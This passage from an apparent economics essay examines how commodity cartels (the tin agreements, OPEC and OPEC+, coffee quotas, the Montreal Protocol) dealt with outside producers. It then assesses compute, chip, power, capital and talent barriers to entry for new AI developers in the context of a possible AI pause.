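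The Council made the surplus worse by keeping the price floor too high. In 1981 consumption fell to 85 percent of production, yet late that year the Council raised its price range. The Malaysian government had been secretly buying tin, which made the market price misleadingly high. Later, Canada and some other consuming countries wanted to lower the floor, but important decisions needed a two-thirds majority among producers as well as consumers. Malaysia had held 363 of the producers' 1,000 votes under the Fifth Agreement, enough to block a change by itself, and it still had a veto in 1985.

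The buffer stock bought 51,665 tonnes of tin in 1982, when Brazil was still a small exporter, but only 6,727 in 1984. A recession and a floor price that was too high, rather than outside supply, therefore caused most of the surplus that exhausted the Council's money. By 1984, however, Brazilian exports and smuggled tin amounted to more than four times what the buffer stock bought that year. This outside supply helped prevent the members' output cuts from removing the surplus. Without it, the Council might have been able to sell some of its tin instead of buying more.

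The output figures also suggest that falling demand mattered more than outside supply. Between 1980 and 1985, total output outside the communist countries fell by 42,700 tonnes, equal to 83 percent of the loss in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. By this measure, outside supply accounts for only the remaining 17 percent, because Bolivia's decline offset more than half of Brazil's growth. If Bolivia counts as a member throughout, the outside share is 32 percent. The same calculation for OPEC between 1979 and 1985 gave 40 percent. The true share for tin was probably higher, since the figures may miss smuggled ore.

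Mallory ranks the conflict over the agreement's purpose first among the causes, ahead of the failure to deal with outsiders and smuggling. Producers wanted a higher price, while consuming countries had joined to make it more stable. This conflict explains why the Council kept a price floor it could not afford, but agreement on a high price would not have been enough either. A British parliamentary committee concluded that export controls covering only about half of world output were bound to fail. Prest (1986), in *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement*, argues that a commodity agreement needs both a realistic price and control over a high proportion of production. An unrealistic price weakens that control because it rewards outsiders for expanding, which reduces the members' share of production.

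Exchange rates largely determined when the collapse came. The Council set its floor price in Malaysian ringgits, which followed the US dollar, but did most of its borrowing and trading in pounds. As the dollar rose, the floor went from £7,000 a tonne in July 1982 to more than £10,000 in early 1985, so each purchase cost the Council more. When the pound recovered sharply in the spring of 1985, the tin that the Council had pledged to its banks lost value in pounds. The banks asked for more security, which the Council could not fully provide.

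Anderson and Gilbert suggested in 1988 that the floor might have held if the dollar had kept rising. That could have delayed the default but would not have removed the surplus. Brazil's output grew by almost 6,000 tonnes a year in the three years after the default. Unless demand recovered, the Council would have had to buy that much more tin each year or persuade its members to cut exports again.

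## Recruiting outsiders, undercutting them or shutting them out

The International Tin Council never found an effective way to deal with Brazil, which produced tin outside its agreement. Some groups have done better by recruiting outside producers into the agreement, undercutting them until they stop producing, or shutting them out by persuading buyers to refuse their product.

In the metal market described earlier, eight members have cut to 80 tonnes each, two outsiders have expanded to 120 each, the price is $47.50, and each member earns $1,400 a month. If the outsiders joined and also cut to 80 tonnes, the price would rise to $52.50 and all ten producers would earn $1,800. But the outsiders already earn $2,100, so they would refuse unless the members paid each of them at least $300. The members could afford the $600 because together they would gain $3,200. Real agreements seldom include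 cash payments and usually offer the recruit a generous quota instead, which reverses part of the output cut.

Excluding outsiders costs the members little. If buyers refused to take more than 100 tonnes from each outsider, the price would return to $50 and a member would earn $1,600. The buyers would pay $2.50 more per tonne, so they would need another reason to cooperate.

Undercutting would fail in this market because every producer has the same cost of $30, so a price low enough to stop the outsiders would also leave the members with no profit. It can work only if the members have lower costs than the outsiders and enough idle capacity to replace their output.

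### When undercutting pays

Behar and Ritz (2016), in *OPEC vs US shale*, modelled OPEC's choice as shale output grew. In the model, outside producers pump at full capacity if the price covers their costs and otherwise stop. Shale has the highest costs. OPEC can accommodate shale by setting the price that earns OPEC the most while shale produces at capacity, or squeeze shale by lowering the price to shale's cost and taking over its sales.

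In one of the paper's examples, buyers would take 250 units of oil if it were free and one unit fewer for each dollar added to the price. OPEC's costs are zero, shale costs $50 a unit, and nobody else produces. If OPEC squeezes, it sells 200 units at $50 and earns $10,000, regardless of shale's capacity. The table compares this with accommodating shale.

| Shale capacity | Price if OPEC accommodates | OPEC's sales | OPEC's profit | Better choice for OPEC |
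|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $115 | 115 | $13,225 | Accommodate |
| 50 | $100 | 100 | $10,000 | Either |
| 80 | $85 | 85 | $7,225 | Squeeze |

Once shale capacity passes 50 units, OPEC does best by doubling its output, and the price halves. A small increase in outside supply can therefore cause a large fall in price.

Weak demand also favours a squeeze. It reduces OPEC's sales under either strategy, but it lowers the price only if OPEC accommodates, because the squeeze price depends on shale's cost alone. Extra output from other outside producers has the same effect. A squeeze is also more attractive when members cannot agree to restrain output, since it does not require them to. A fall in shale's costs makes a squeeze less attractive because OPEC has to lower the price further.

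Behar and Ritz then fitted the model to the oil market in the second quarter of 2014, when oil sold for $106 a barrel and shale cost, by their estimate, $85 to produce. Shale capacity was 4.0 mb/d, and squeezing shale would have earned OPEC more only if capacity had exceeded 5.5 mb/d. By their equations, OPEC would have earned only slightly more by accommodating shale, about $3.2 billion a day, than by squeezing it, $3.0 billion. A 3 percent fall in demand or a rise in shale's cost to $92 would have made squeezing more profitable.

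This shows only that a squeeze could have been rational. Behar and Ritz could not observe how well OPEC's members cooperated, so they chose the value that made the model fit. In the scenario closest to the events of 2015, with oil at $55, they set cooperation just low enough to make squeezing more profitable than accommodating. If the members had cooperated as well as they did in early 2014, by the same equations accommodating would have produced a price of about $94 and a profit of $2.4 billion a day, compared with $1.8 billion from squeezing. The argument for a price war in that scenario therefore depends on the members being unable to cut output together.

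### The price war of 2014–16

In November 2014, with the oil price already falling, OPEC decided not to cut output. Saudi officials argued that high-cost producers should reduce supply instead, though the Saudi oil minister later denied declaring war on shale. OPEC raised output by about 1.25 mb/d in 2015 and by roughly another 1 mb/d in 2016. The monthly average price of Brent fell from $112 in June 2014 to $38 in December 2015, according to EIA's *OPEC members' net oil export revenue in 2015 drops to lowest level* (2016).

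US crude output kept growing for another five months. The EIA puts the peak at almost 9.7 mb/d in April 2015, with most of the later decline in states that produce shale oil. Daily Energy Insider reported that output reached a low of 8.6 mb/d in September 2016, about 11 percent below the peak, and recovered to 8.8 mb/d by December. In late 2016, shale output was about 0.75 mb/d, or 16 percent, below its own peak.

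The squeeze did less damage than the model implies, because in the model all shale has the same cost and production stops altogether when the price falls below it. Actual costs varied from site to site, and they fell. The average break-even price of a new shale well dropped from $75 in 2014 to about $40 in 2016, as companies became more efficient and drilled only their best sites. Some had also sold their oil in advance at the old price. In the model, even a drop in shale's cost from $85 to $78 would have raised the capacity at which a squeeze is profitable from 5.5 to 7.0 mb/d.

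OPEC's revenue fell much further than shale output. By OPEC's own figures, its members' petroleum exports were worth $1.10 trillion in 2013 and $965 billion in 2014, according to Reuters (2015). They earned $518 billion in 2015, according to Fox Business' *OPEC Petroleum Export Revenue Down By Nearly Half In 2015*, and $446 billion in 2016, according to the energy newsletter MEES. Revenue therefore fell 54 percent from 2014 to 2016, while OPEC was selling more oil. EIA's *OPEC net oil revenues in 2016 were the lowest since 2004* (2017) gives a similar figure of $433 billion for 2016.

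Behar and Ritz point out that OPEC's revenue should be compared with what it would have earned by cutting output in the same weak market, so lower revenue does not by itself prove that OPEC chose badly. *The 2014-16 oil price collapse in retrospect*, by the World Bank economists Stocker, Baffes and colleagues, attributes the collapse mostly to supply, particularly to rapid efficiency gains in shale. In the $55 scenario, the price would have dropped from $106 to about $65 even if OPEC had accommodated shale, so the squeeze accounts for only $10 of the $51 fall. But this estimate again assumes that the members were cooperating badly.

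The price war slowed shale for about eighteen months. US output rose by 0.5 mb/d in 2017, once the price had recovered somewhat, and later set new records. Behar and Ritz stress that squeezing outsiders can be profitable even if high prices do not return, but in that case members have to accept the low price for as long as the outsiders could come back. For shale that may be a very long time, since the oil stays in the ground and companies can hire new crews within months.

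Undercutting is even less promising against conventional oilfields like those in the North Sea, which kept pumping after 1986. The economist Robert Mabro argued in 1998 that only an enormous fall in price would close such fields.

A squeeze also increases total output. In Behar and Ritz's calculations for 2014, the world would have used 94.7 million barrels of oil a day after a squeeze instead of 92.0 million. A group that holds back output to reduce the world's total therefore cannot undercut outsiders without giving up its aim.

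### Recruiting Russia and others

OPEC changed course in late 2016. Its members agreed to cut about 1.2 mb/d, and Russia and ten other countries agreed to cut almost 0.6 mb/d more, which began the OPEC+ alliance. The EIA considers the alliance largely a response to the price fall that shale had caused, yet none of the recruits was a shale producer. The hundreds of private shale companies would have been difficult to bring into any agreement, and US antitrust law forbids them to fix output among themselves.

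A group that covers more of the market has more power over the price. OPEC produced 35 percent of the world's crude oil in 2025, and OPEC+ produced 46 percent. With a demand elasticity of 0.34 and the post-shale estimate of 0.53 for fringe supply, the Landes and Posner formula gives a Lerner index of 0.51 for OPEC alone and 0.73 for OPEC+. Leakage falls only from 50 to 46 percent, because producers outside OPEC+ still supply more than half of the market. The comparison assumes that recruits restrict output as much as the original members do.

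Saudi Arabia had particular reason to want partners. Rioux and colleagues found in simulations that it would lose by restraining output alone, because its market share is too small and world demand too responsive to price. They also estimate that the average price between 2020 and 2025 would have been up to $11 a barrel lower if no producer had restrained output.

In 2017, the first year of the joint cuts, OPEC's output fell by 0.93 mb/d and US output rose by 0.50 mb/d, according to 24/7 Wall St. (2018). The US increase equaled 54 percent of OPEC's cut, but this figure does not measure leakage, because US output had started to recover before the cuts took effect and the recruits were cutting too. World output fell by 0.70 mb/d, so outside producers evidently did not replace the whole cut. The EIA estimates that OPEC's export revenue rose by 29 percent that year to $567 billion, as reported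 in Daily Energy Insider's *OPEC countries generated 29 pct higher revenues from oil exports in 2017*. Higher prices were a main cause, although demand was also growing.

Recruits also have their own views on their quotas. OPEC+ planned to base its 2027 quotas on the first review of how much each member can produce, but put this off on November 29, 2026. Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026), in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge*, report that the review put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 mb/d. Iraq considers this too low and has warned that it may leave unless its quota rises. Kazakhstan, which was recruited in 2016, has also disputed its figure. The group announced no quotas for 2027, though delegates expected the current ones to continue through March.

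Recruiting an outsider reduces the threat from outside supply but makes disputes over quotas more likely, because one more member has to agree each time the cuts are divided.

### Recruiting China and Brazil into tin quotas

In tin, one outside producer joined the quota system and then ignored its limit. After the International Tin Council defaulted, seven exporting countries, including Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Bolivia, set export quotas through the Association of Tin Producing Countries. The quotas started in March 1987 and were meant to reduce the large stocks the Council had left. Brazil and China stayed outside the association and produced about 40 percent of the world's tin in 1989, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *World Tin Producers Battle Glut*. Thoburn (1994), in *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement*, concluded that sales from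 these two countries did much to make the association's efforts ineffective.

In 1990 Brazil agreed to match the members' planned cut of 6 percent without joining them. But its government had little control over the thousands of independent miners at Bom Futuro, a rich deposit discovered in 1987. Brazil's illegal output was an estimated 12,000 tons a year, most of it from this mine. The government postponed joining, saying it needed more time to stop this production. The head of Bolivia's private miners' association doubted that it could, and thought that a cut of at least 14 percent was necessary to affect the price.

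By the mid-1990s, Brazil was giving up little by cooperating. Wright reports in *Tin*, a chapter of the Canadian Minerals Yearbook for 1994, that Brazil promised to hold its 1995 exports at about 28,500 tonnes. Its mines produced only 19,400 tonnes that year, well below the limit, because low prices and poorer ore had already reduced output. Brazil's largest producer may have made a real sacrifice in 1994, when it announced that it would halve its output to support the price.

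China joined the association in 1994, and the members' share of world mine output rose from 39 to about 64 percent. Within eight months China had exported 10,100 tonnes more than its quota for the whole year. In 1995 it exported 44,400 tonnes against a quota of 20,000, as Wright reports in the chapter for 1996. The excess was more than a quarter of the association's 90,600-tonne limit for all members combined.

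Chinese tin had weakened the quotas from outside the association before 1994, and it continued to do so after China joined. Recruitment still helped somewhat, because the association could now hold China to a quota that China had accepted. The Chinese government tightened its export rules in September 1994 and again in 1996. In the first half of 1996, China exported about 10,500 tonnes, less than its half-year quota of 12,500, although lower production and growing demand at home also held exports down.

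By then the members had debated whether the quotas were doing any good and had decided, in September 1995, to end them after June 1996. China exported another 25,600 tonnes in the six months after the quotas ended. Thailand and Australia left the association at the end of 1996.

While the association was trying to recruit Brazil and China, new supply came from Peru, where one company raised its output from 4,800 tonnes in 1990 to 22,300 in 1995. That increase was almost as large as Brazil's mine output in 1995.

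Market conditions probably mattered more than the quotas throughout, and the quotas may have had little effect. Tin stocks fell from 42,400 tonnes in September 1994 to 25,000 at the end of 1995, and the average price rose from $2.48 to $2.82 a pound, even though China was exceeding its quota by more than ever. World consumption grew by 4 percent in 1995.

### Coffee importers as enforcers

The International Coffee Agreements, which set export quotas for much of the period between 1963 and 1989, had the help of consuming countries. The governments of the main ones, including the United States, joined as importing members. When quotas were in force, the importing members' customs services checked each shipment from an exporting member for a certificate showing that it counted against that country's quota. Importing members also had to limit their total imports from non-member exporters to roughly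 the average of an earlier period.

A coffee producer outside the agreement could therefore keep its existing sales to the richest markets but not increase them. This removed most of the advantage of staying out, and nearly every exporting country joined. Consumers in the importing countries paid higher prices as a result. The US government accepted the arrangement mainly because it feared that cheap coffee would destabilise Latin American governments during the Cold War.

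Coffee export quotas did not cover sales to importing countries outside the agreement, among them the Soviet Union and several countries in the Middle East. Exporting members sold their surplus there at a discount, sometimes for about half of what importing members paid. Dealers then got around the quotas by using false papers to send some of the cheap coffee on to member countries, and traders called this diverted coffee "tourist coffee". At a price gap of 40 cents a pound, a dealer would make about $53 before expenses on each standard 60-kilogram bag.

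The import limits had largely dealt with outside producers, but members could still sell beyond their quotas wherever customs officers did not check. The discounts also annoyed the United States, because its consumers were paying more than Soviet ones. Both the discounts and a dispute over how to divide the quotas among exporters contributed to the failure to agree on new quotas in 1989. The average coffee price fell from about $1.16 a pound in 1988 to about $0.72 in 1990. The quotas had evidently been supporting the price, though exporters also made the fall steeper by releasing coffee they had been storing.

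### Trade bans under the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that damage the ozone layer. The parties wanted to reduce production worldwide, so the treaty could have failed if factories had moved to countries outside it. To prevent this, it required parties to ban imports of the main CFCs from non-parties starting in 1990 and exports to them starting in 1993. Further rules covered goods that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and car air conditioners. A non-party could avoid the bans by showing that it met the same limits.

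These bans went further than the coffee limits. Non-parties that made CFCs lost their main export markets, and the others lost their main suppliers. US export controls on AI chips also aim to deny outsiders a supply.

Every member of the United Nations eventually ratified the protocol, so parties rarely had to use the trade bans. It is uncertain how much the threat of the bans mattered, because the treaty also made joining attractive. Developing countries that used little of the chemicals had ten extra years to comply, and in 1990 the parties created a fund to help pay for their conversion. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Chemical companies were also developing substitutes, which made the restraint cheaper for everyone. The bans probably helped persuade some countries with large export industries, but the protocol is better evidence for combining exclusion with recruitment than for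 exclusion alone.

Here too, much of the later leakage came from inside the agreement. During the 1990s smugglers brought thousands of tonnes of CFCs a year into the United States and Europe, partly from Russia, which was late in ending production, and partly from developing countries that could still make them legally. After 2012, scientists measuring the atmosphere found that emissions of one of the main CFCs were rising, although reported production had ended. They traced about 7,000 tonnes a year of the increase to eastern China, where the most likely source was illegal new production. The emissions fell again after the findings became public and the Chinese government acted against illegal producers. Bans on trade with non-parties could not have prevented these emissions, because China had been a party for more than twenty years.

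### The United Arab Emirates leaves OPEC

Losing a member reverses the effect of recruiting one. The UAE's departure on May 1, 2026, reduces OPEC's share of world crude output from 35 to 31 percent, based on the EIA's 2025 figures. Under the same assumptions as before, the Lerner index for OPEC+ falls from 0.73 to 0.65 without the UAE.

The UAE had an obvious reason to leave. OPEC+ had limited it to 3.41 mb/d, according to ENGINE (2026), while the EIA put its capacity at 4.2 mb/d. The extra 0.8 mb/d would increase the country's sales by about 24 percent but world output by only about 1 percent. If the remaining members kept their output unchanged, the long-run elasticities used above imply that the price would fall by about 1.5 percent. The UAE's revenue would rise by more than a fifth, and all other producers' revenue would fall slightly.

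The UAE said it wanted to prioritize expanding its capacity, according to Zawya's *UAE's post‑OPEC expansion push to lift oil output above 5mln bpd*. The International Energy Agency (IEA) expects the country's output to exceed 5 mb/d in 2027.

Output has so far moved in the expected direction. OPEC's disputed figures put the UAE 470,000 barrels a day above its former quota in September. The IEA's estimate for that month, 4.4 million barrels a day, would double that excess, according to MarineLink.

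The Iran war makes it nearly impossible to say how much of this increase came from leaving. When the exit took effect, the closure of the Strait of Hormuz was limiting the UAE far more than any quota. Times of Oman's *Opec's global crude output share could fall from 35% to 31%* (2026) reports the EIA's estimate that the closure was cutting the country's production by 1.35 mb/d in May. Production later recovered, in large part because the UAE had a pipeline that carries up to 1.8 mb/d to a port outside the strait and was willing to move oil by ship despite the danger. Among the Gulf members of OPEC, only Saudi Arabia had a similar route.

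Quotas were not restraining most of the remaining members in the region either. In September, all of them except Oman pumped less than their quotas allowed. In October, producers with quotas were still supplying 1.1 mb/d less than before the war, according to *OPEC+ Data Deck (November 2026)* (Johnston, 2026). The UAE was therefore adding oil to a market that was short of it, whereas normally its extra output would have undone a deliberate cut. *Opec+ holds December oil output targets steady as Iran war disrupts supply* (The National, 2026) reported that Brent was above $117 when the group left its December targets unchanged. At that price, OPEC+ might have let the UAE pump more even if the country had remained a member.

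Rahul Choudhary, an analyst at the consultancy Rystad Energy, thinks leaving clearly helped, though not all analysts consider it the main cause. Saudi Arabia, which stayed in OPEC and also had a pipeline around the strait, would be a more informative comparison, but attacks on its pipeline in September spoil that comparison too.

The exit also makes it harder for OPEC to fight another price war. Because the UAE held much of the group's idle capacity, the EIA lowered its forecast of OPEC's spare capacity in 2027 from 3.8 to 2.5 mb/d, according to Report's *OPEC spare capacity to average 2.5M bpd in 2027, EIA says*. Behar and Ritz calculated that in 2014 OPEC needed to raise output by 6.6 mb/d to squeeze out shale.

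A better test will come when Gulf exports recover and quotas begin to limit output again. The remaining members will then have to cut more to hold the price or accept a lower one, and Iraq will have to decide whether to carry out its threat. By the review's figures, Iraq could sell about 11 percent more than its December quota if it left. Iraq believes its capacity is higher, so it presumably expects a larger gain.

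## Barriers to entry, and whether compute and capital keep new AI developers out

American salt producers could never keep their prices up for long, because new competitors needed so little to start. A new AI developer needs much more, including many thousands of specialised chips, enough electricity to run them, and people who know how to train a large model. These requirements could protect an AI pause from entrants that never agreed to it. Matching the best models costs more every year, but matching any existing model costs less, so the protection is weaker against an entrant that would settle for an older model's abilities.

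### Bain's definition and Stigler's

In 1956, the economist Joe Bain published the first thorough study of barriers to entry, which he defined as anything that lets established firms keep prices above cost without attracting new firms. He counted large capital requirements and economies of scale as barriers. In 1968, George Stigler proposed a narrower definition that included only costs that a new firm has to bear and established firms do not (Truth on the Market, *What Is a Barrier to Entry?*, 2023).

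Suppose training a competitive model costs $1 billion. An established developer with 10 million subscribers needs to recover $100 from each, while a new developer that expects one million subscribers would need to recover $1,000 each. The established developer can charge several hundred dollars more than its own cost, and a newcomer that matched its price would still lose money.

The training run is therefore a barrier in Bain's sense but not in Stigler's, because the established developer paid for its own run and will have to pay again for its next model. US courts have split in the same way. In 1984 a federal appeals court treated the need for a large capital outlay as an important barrier in a case against AT&T. In 1986 another used Stigler's definition and found no barriers in the insurance industry.

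Critics object that Bain's definition is circular, since it identifies a barrier by the profits that result from it. Centro Competencia points out that it also misses legal bans on entry in industries where prices are competitive. The definition could miss barriers in AI too. According to the research institute Epoch AI, Anthropic's optimistic projection for 2025 was a loss of $5.2 billion, before interest, tax and depreciation, on revenue of $4.5 billion. On a strict reading of Bain, no barrier protected a company losing that much, even though very few others could have built its models.

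Bain's broader definition of a barrier to entry is more useful for a restraint agreement, because it matters only whether outsiders can produce. A cost that every developer has to pay still keeps out those who cannot raise the money. Stigler's definition helps to identify costs that fall on particular outsiders. The clearest example is US export controls on advanced chips, which raise costs for Chinese developers but not for American ones.

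### The frontier gets dearer and a fixed capability gets cheaper

According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the compute used to train frontier language models (the most capable at a given time) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them has grown 3.5-fold a year. The cost grows more slowly because a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49 percent more performance each year.

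Earlier estimates of cost growth were lower. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) found in *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?* that costs had risen two- to threefold a year for eight years, and expected the largest models to cost more than $1 billion by 2027. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, cost about $40 million in hardware and energy. If that cost grew 2.4 times a year from then, it would reach about $1 billion at the end of 2026. At 3.5 times a year, it would exceed $4 billion. Developers rarely publish the cost of a single training run, so the true figure could lie outside this range.

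Spending by whole companies is better documented. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026) reports Epoch's estimate that Anthropic spent $9.7 billion in 2025, including $6.8 billion on compute. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, up from $433 million for the whole of 2023. Much of this pays for running models for customers, so an entrant that only wanted to train a model would need less.

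The cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls because chips improve and developers learn to get the same result with less computing. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, measured the gain from better methods by training small models with the public methods and datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data cut the compute needed for a given test score by a factor of 12.0, and better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. These gains were mostly independent, so together they cut it by a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. Chips also provide 1.49 times as much computing per dollar each year, which brings the combined gain to a factor of 2.8 a year.

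At that rate, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $357 million in a year and $128 million in two. It would reach $100 million, a tenth of the original cost, after about 2.2 years (log 10 ÷ log 2.8). If frontier costs kept growing 3.5-fold a year, the best models would cost about $16 billion to train by then.

Whether compute and capital keep new AI developers out depends heavily on how fast methods improve. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, mentions rumours of tenfold yearly gains at AI companies. The table shows how much difference such rates would make.

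| Yearly gain from better methods | Yearly fall in the cost of a fixed capability | Years until it costs a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| None, only better chips | 1.5-fold | 5.8 |
| 1.9-fold (Patel and Han) | 2.8-fold | 2.2 |
| 3-fold | 4.5-fold | 1.5 |
| 10-fold (rumoured) | 15-fold | 0.9 |

Patel and Han's estimate comes from very small training runs, of at most 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations. The largest run of known size, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 50 million times as many (5 × 10<sup>26</sup>), according to Epoch AI. Patel and Han suspect that careful data selection matters less for large models. Their estimate also covers only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and leaves out the reinforcement learning that follows, in which the model practises tasks and learns from the results. Two years is a reasonable central guess, but one year or four would not be surprising.

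### Advanced chips and memory

Nvidia designs most AI chips, and Google designs its own with Broadcom. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A new developer cannot realistically make its own chips, so it has to buy or rent them from the same few suppliers as everyone else.

Analysts measure computing capacity in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* explains that they divide a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. By this measure, the largest known AI data center is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, owned by SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models. Its capacity is equal to 1.5 million H100s. According to Epoch, the five developers with the most compute in late 2025 were SpaceXAI, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

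Outside these five, large American cloud companies such as Microsoft and Amazon can buy chips in similar quantities. Chinese companies cannot legally do so because the United States has restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them since October 2022. As a result, Chinese developers increasingly use chips from Huawei.

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with the capacity of about 81,000 H100s, around 5 percent of Colossus 2. It cost an estimated $6.4 billion, or $79,000 per H100 equivalent. A typical one-gigawatt data center costs $38 billion up front. If Colossus 2, which is roughly that size, cost about the same, its computing cost around $25,000 per H100 equivalent. This rough comparison suggests that export controls make Chinese developers who use domestic chips pay about three times as much for computing,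 which is a barrier to entry even by Stigler's definition.

Memory is another bottleneck. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which passes data to the processor very quickly and comes mostly from SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. This memory makes up 63 percent of the cost of an AI chip's components, up from 52 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026, and that this ratio will fall to 11 in 2028 as Chinese production grows. But Nvidia's lead in computing power per gigabyte of memory will widen from almost threefold to ninefold over the same period.

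Multiplying the two ratios puts Nvidia's total output at roughly 200 times Huawei's in 2026 and 100 times in 2028. Huawei would therefore gain much less than its growing memory supply suggests. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* similarly concludes that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave it at less than half of Nvidia's.

National output determines how many customers a country's developers can serve and how many experiments they can run, but a single training run needs only a small part of it. An H100 can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second in the arithmetic commonly used for training. If it achieves 40 percent of that in practice, Colossus 2 could repeat Grok 4's training in about ten days. The Huawei site would need six months, assuming its chips work as efficiently as Nvidia's.

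Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips whenever they can get them. But some have started to train models without them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, a claim examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*. Chinese chips therefore seem good enough to reproduce what US developers did a year or two ago, but not what they are doing now.

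### Electricity and capital

For a new entrant, the wait for electricity is a bigger obstacle than the cost. A one-gigawatt data center, which uses about as much power as a million US homes, has operating expenses of $0.9 billion a year, little more than 2 percent of what it costs to build. It takes about two years to find a site, connect it to the grid and build the data center. That is several times as long as a shale well takes, but shorter than most of the oilfields developed after 1973 took.

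An outsider with modest aims may also need less than two years. Horinger runs on 170 megawatts, and an entrant can rent space in a finished data center instead of building one. Chinese developers can probably get power more easily than American ones, because China has been adding generating capacity much faster. But they need more of it, since Horinger uses roughly three times as much electricity per unit of computing as Colossus 2.

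Capital is the barrier that has grown most. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts OpenAI's compute commitments for 2026 at about $50 billion. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies expected to invest almost $700 billion that year. Even these companies are reaching the limit of what their operations can fund. Epoch found that the combined investment of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their cash from operations by the third quarter.

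In an August 2026 case study of Anthropic, Epoch concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to more frontier compute. This is weaker evidence about new entrants, because Anthropic already had customers and investors could judge it by its sales. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of the combined AI revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, so on average each earns about a thirtieth of what each of those two does. Alibaba and Tencent can subsidise AI from their other businesses, but smaller developers such as Z.ai and MiniMax depend much more on investors.

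Many governments could also afford the $1 billion to $4 billion estimated above for a frontier training run, and a government that wanted a model for security reasons would not need customers. Getting the chips and a team that could use them would be harder than finding the money.

### Skilled staff and unpublished methods

Staff cost less than compute, which takes 57 to 70 percent of all spending at Anthropic, MiniMax and Z.ai. But people who have already trained very large models are scarce, and established developers can afford very high salaries to keep them. Epoch estimates that Anthropic earns about $14 million in revenue per employee and OpenAI $6.5 million.

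High pay does not always keep AI researchers at established developers. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and several later start-ups began the same way. China also trains many AI researchers, and DeepSeek built a strong team largely from graduates of Chinese universities. The need for skilled staff probably excludes fewer serious entrants than the other barriers do.

Staff who leave also take knowledge with them, and the leading developers now publish little about how they train their models. When the evaluation organisation METR studied how far AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying it did this to protect "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". OpenAI's chief scientist,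 Jakub Pachocki, wrote that publishing even a simple measure of his company's progress would help its competitors.

Companies have other motives for secrecy, but they would hardly guard their methods this closely if rivals could easily work them out. Secret methods slow an entrant down, though Stigler might not have counted them as a barrier, since the established developers had to pay for the research too. It is hard to say how much they slow entrants, because public knowledge has also improved quickly. The 44-fold gain that Patel and Han measured came entirely from methods and data that anyone could use.

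### Ways around the barriers

An entrant can avoid having to discover everything itself by training its model to imitate a stronger model's answers, a technique called distillation. The new model learns from these answers how to solve problems that the stronger model's developer spent heavily to teach. Distillation requires only the answers, so it works even when the developer keeps the model's weights secret. Developers forbid rivals from doing this and try to detect it, but they cannot easily stop it while selling access to the public. Distillation helps entrants catch up more than it helps them overtake, because it requires a stronger model to learn from.

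Renting compute reduces the capital that an entrant needs. A training run the size of Grok 4's takes about 350 million H100-hours at the efficiency assumed earlier, or about five months on 100,000 H100s. Renting them at $2 an hour each would cost about $700 million, compared with tens of billions to build a large data center. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI compute probably lies outside the frontier developers, so there is in principle plenty to rent, but demand has exceeded supply in 2026. A newcomer has to compete for capacity with customers who signed long contracts earlier.

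However, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter increases about 2.5-fold a year. Chinese chips add to the supply, and Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that they already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones.

Export controls have also been imperfect, because smugglers bring some restricted chips into China and Chinese companies can rent chips in other countries. ChinaTalk argues that the US government cannot know how much of this happens unless cloud companies have to identify their customers. Nobody outside the trade has a reliable figure, but estimates of Chinese compute that count only legal purchases and domestic production are probably too low.

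The effect of smuggling depends on what is smuggled as well as how much. Epoch estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as China will produce for it in 2028, it would make only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, because its processors are much slower. Finished Nvidia chips would help a Chinese developer far more. Relaxing export controls could have a larger effect than smuggling. The Council on Foreign Relations, which wants to keep the controls, calculates that selling China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

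### Why cheaper training also helps the largest developers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, argue that falling costs will not necessarily erase the leaders' advantage. When training becomes more efficient, more developers can afford any given level of performance, which they call the access effect. But every developer can also reach a higher level with the money it already has, which they call the performance effect. Both ideas come from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020), which applied them to training data.

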